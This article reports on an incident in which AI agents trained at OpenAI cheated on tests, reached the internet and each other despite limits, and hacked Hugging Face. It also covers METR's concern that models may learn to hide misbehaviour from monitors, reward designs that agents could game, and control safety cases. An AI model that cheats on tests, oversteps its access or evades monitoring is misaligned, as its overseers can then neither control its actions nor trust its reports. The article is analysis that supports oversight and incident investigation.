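METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated openly, since this suggested that OpenAI could also detect more dangerous tendencies. It said it might worry more if a later model appeared to behave much better, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. This concern is reasonable, but it makes the evidence hard to interpret, since both good and bad behaviour can then be a warning. Outsiders need another test, such as planting known misbehaviour in a model and checking whether the monitors find it.

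The attack was still far from a permanent loss of control. The agents were pursuing a passing score and seldom tried to deceive people, and the attack slowed when many of their runs ended. They sometimes failed to coordinate and blocked one another's work. OpenAI shut down the whole family of internal models within days of recognising what was happening. A catastrophe would require agents that can keep operating after their developer tries to stop them, and no agent did so in these incidents.

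### What the developers changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, locked away the internal model and stopped all training based on it. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when the company published its findings on 26 August. The pause gave engineers time to strengthen the test environments, though OpenAI said it significantly set back the company's research.

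OpenAI now requires automatic monitoring of written reasoning whenever it gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during training or testing. The most serious alerts go to staff at any hour. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the work. This reverses the approach staff took on 27 June, when they let a suspicious run continue.

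OpenAI is also changing its rewards so that agents can earn points by reporting a broken task or stopping safely. If a correct report earns half a point, cheating on an impossible task earns more on average only when the monitor catches fewer than half of the attempts. But the company has to check the reports. If honest work on a hard task succeeds only 20% of the time, an agent that earns half a point for any report will score higher by reporting every hard task as broken.

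Other planned rewards are meant to discourage deception and cheating, but they could recreate the problem that Baker and colleagues found in 2025 if they penalise a model for what it writes in its reasoning. METR praised OpenAI for refraining from such penalties. OpenAI will have to keep refraining from them while it assigns many more people and programs to reduce bad behaviour.

Safety cases could make such precautions easier to judge. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an agent that works inside an AI company and might try to steal data. The argument depends on testers who try to make a model defeat the safeguards. If the testers fail, the company still has to show that they tried hard enough and that the safeguards work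 as well in real use.

A safety case for a training run is harder to make because the model changes during the run. The company would need to state in advance what the model might become able to do, which safeguards would contain it and which observations would lead the company to stop the run. In OpenAI's case, a claim that the agents could not reach the internet or each other would have been disproved in late May, when an employee saw them do both. A written safety case would have helped only if that observation had automatically reached someone with the authority to stop the run.

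Anthropic urged other laboratories to review their tests as it had done. METR also wants independent researchers to investigate serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the researchers would first establish what the agents did and whether the agents tried to deceive people, then trace the behaviour to its causes in training and check whether the developer's remedies address those causes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and require deep access to the company's systems. The Hugging Face investigation covered only the first part. OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only one week of events, which excluded the training runs where the behaviour began, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).
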